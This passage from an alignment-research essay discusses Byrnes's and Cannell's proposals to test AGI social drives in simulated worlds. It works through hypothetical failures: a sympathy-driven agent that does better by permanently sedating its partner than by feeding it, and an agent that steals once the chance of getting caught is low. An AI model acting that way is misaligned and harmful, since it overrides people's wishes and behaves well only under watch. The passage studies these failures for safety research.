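To deal with all such gaps, Cannell wants agents that learn and serve the values of many kinds of agent in many worlds, so that humans are one more case. If a design succeeded in all of 30 varied worlds, its true failure rate would probably be below 10 per cent, and after 300 successes without a failure it would probably be below 1 per cent. These limits hold only if the real world resembles a random draw from the same collection. But the real world has computers, which the researchers would have deliberately left out of every world in the collection.

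Byrnes's warning seems right for a final decision about releasing an AGI, but researchers can use small experiments to study the gap between worlds. They could train agents on a grid where every partner has a visible body, then add partners that can only send messages, and see whether the agents' sympathy extends to them. If it doesn't, testing the drive in more ordinary worlds would add little reassurance.

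### Is the wish for status innate?

Some of the disagreements between Byrnes and Cannell could be tested long before anyone has a human-level agent. One is about how many social drives people have. Byrnes estimates that Cannell expects about five innate social reactions, while Byrnes expects about 30. Cannell thinks much of the remaining research is working out these mechanisms, then testing and improving them in simulated worlds.

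Status is a good example. Cannell argues that children learn to want it because their parents' opinions strongly affect what happens to them. He thinks a general drive for control, or empowerment, is enough to explain this, since a baby learns to control its parents' beliefs the same way it learns to control its arms. Byrnes believes the desire for status comes from an innate social drive, although by 2026 he described this drive as a liking for approval, with status-seeking as only one of its results.

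A small world could compare an empowerment drive with an approval drive. A parent would hand out food when the young agent pleased it, so agents with either drive should learn to please the parent. Later, the agent would be able to gather all its own food, and the parent's opinion would no longer affect anything else. An agent with only the empowerment drive should gradually stop trying to please the parent, while one with an approval drive should continue. The test would show whether empowerment alone can produce a lasting wish for approval in that kind of learner, but it wouldn't settle how human children work.

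### Building a world around a predicted failure

In 2026, Byrnes was still looking for a plan that could plausibly work. He wrote that researchers have to find one first and can then make it easier to test in advance. He eventually wants a list of the plan's assumptions and a way to test each one. When he revised his open problems that January, he gave secure test worlds three stars out of five, partly because he did not know the topic well, and kept five for social instincts.

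His recent work suggests specific failures to look for. One is that an agent with sympathy alone may want people to feel good regardless of what they want. If powerful, such an agent might keep everyone permanently drugged. Yoshida and Man's sympathy drive should fail in much the same way if the world makes that possible.

Suppose the partner loses a unit of energy at every step and the agent feeds it every fourth step. The partner's distance from its set point runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3, averaging 1.5. At a weight of 0.5, this adds 0.75 to the average distance the agent is trying to reduce. If the world also has a plant that puts the partner to sleep forever and keeps its energy at the set point, sedating the partner reduces the added distance to zero, so the agent does better than it would by feeding it.

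The designer of an ordinary survival game has little reason to include such a plant, but an experimenter can add one to a purpose-built grid with a few lines of code, already knowing what the theory predicts. The partner could also have its own project, such as collecting shells, so that the records would show what the partner lost by falling asleep. The experimenter could then add a drive for approval and see whether the partner's objections stop the agent.

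Byrnes hopes that approval would restrain sympathy in this way, but he worries that this restraint may depend on some chance of getting caught. Arguing as an optimist, he says that people take pride in their honesty and can care how they would look even to a cartoon character, who will never catch them. Arguing as a pessimist, he replies that people need occasional contact with others who can really disapprove, and that they often go wrong when they have unchecked power.

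A small world can vary that chance directly. Suppose theft brings the agent 2 units of reward and getting caught costs it 10. In the last column, the agent also has a sympathy drive with a weight of 0.5, and the theft costs its partner 5 units:

| Chance of getting caught | Value of theft to an agent that only fears punishment | Value of theft with sympathy added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | −5.5 |
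| 10% | +1 | −1.5 |
| 0% | +2 | −0.5 |

The first agent should start stealing once the chance of being caught falls below 20 per cent, while the second should never steal with these payoffs. The formula gives no clear answer for an agent with an approval drive, because its behaviour depends on whether it has learned to disapprove of itself. The experimenter could steadily strengthen this agent until no partner could catch it, and record how long its restraint lasted. In half of the runs, a partner would still occasionally discover a theft. If restraint survived only in those runs, the pessimist would be right about that drive.
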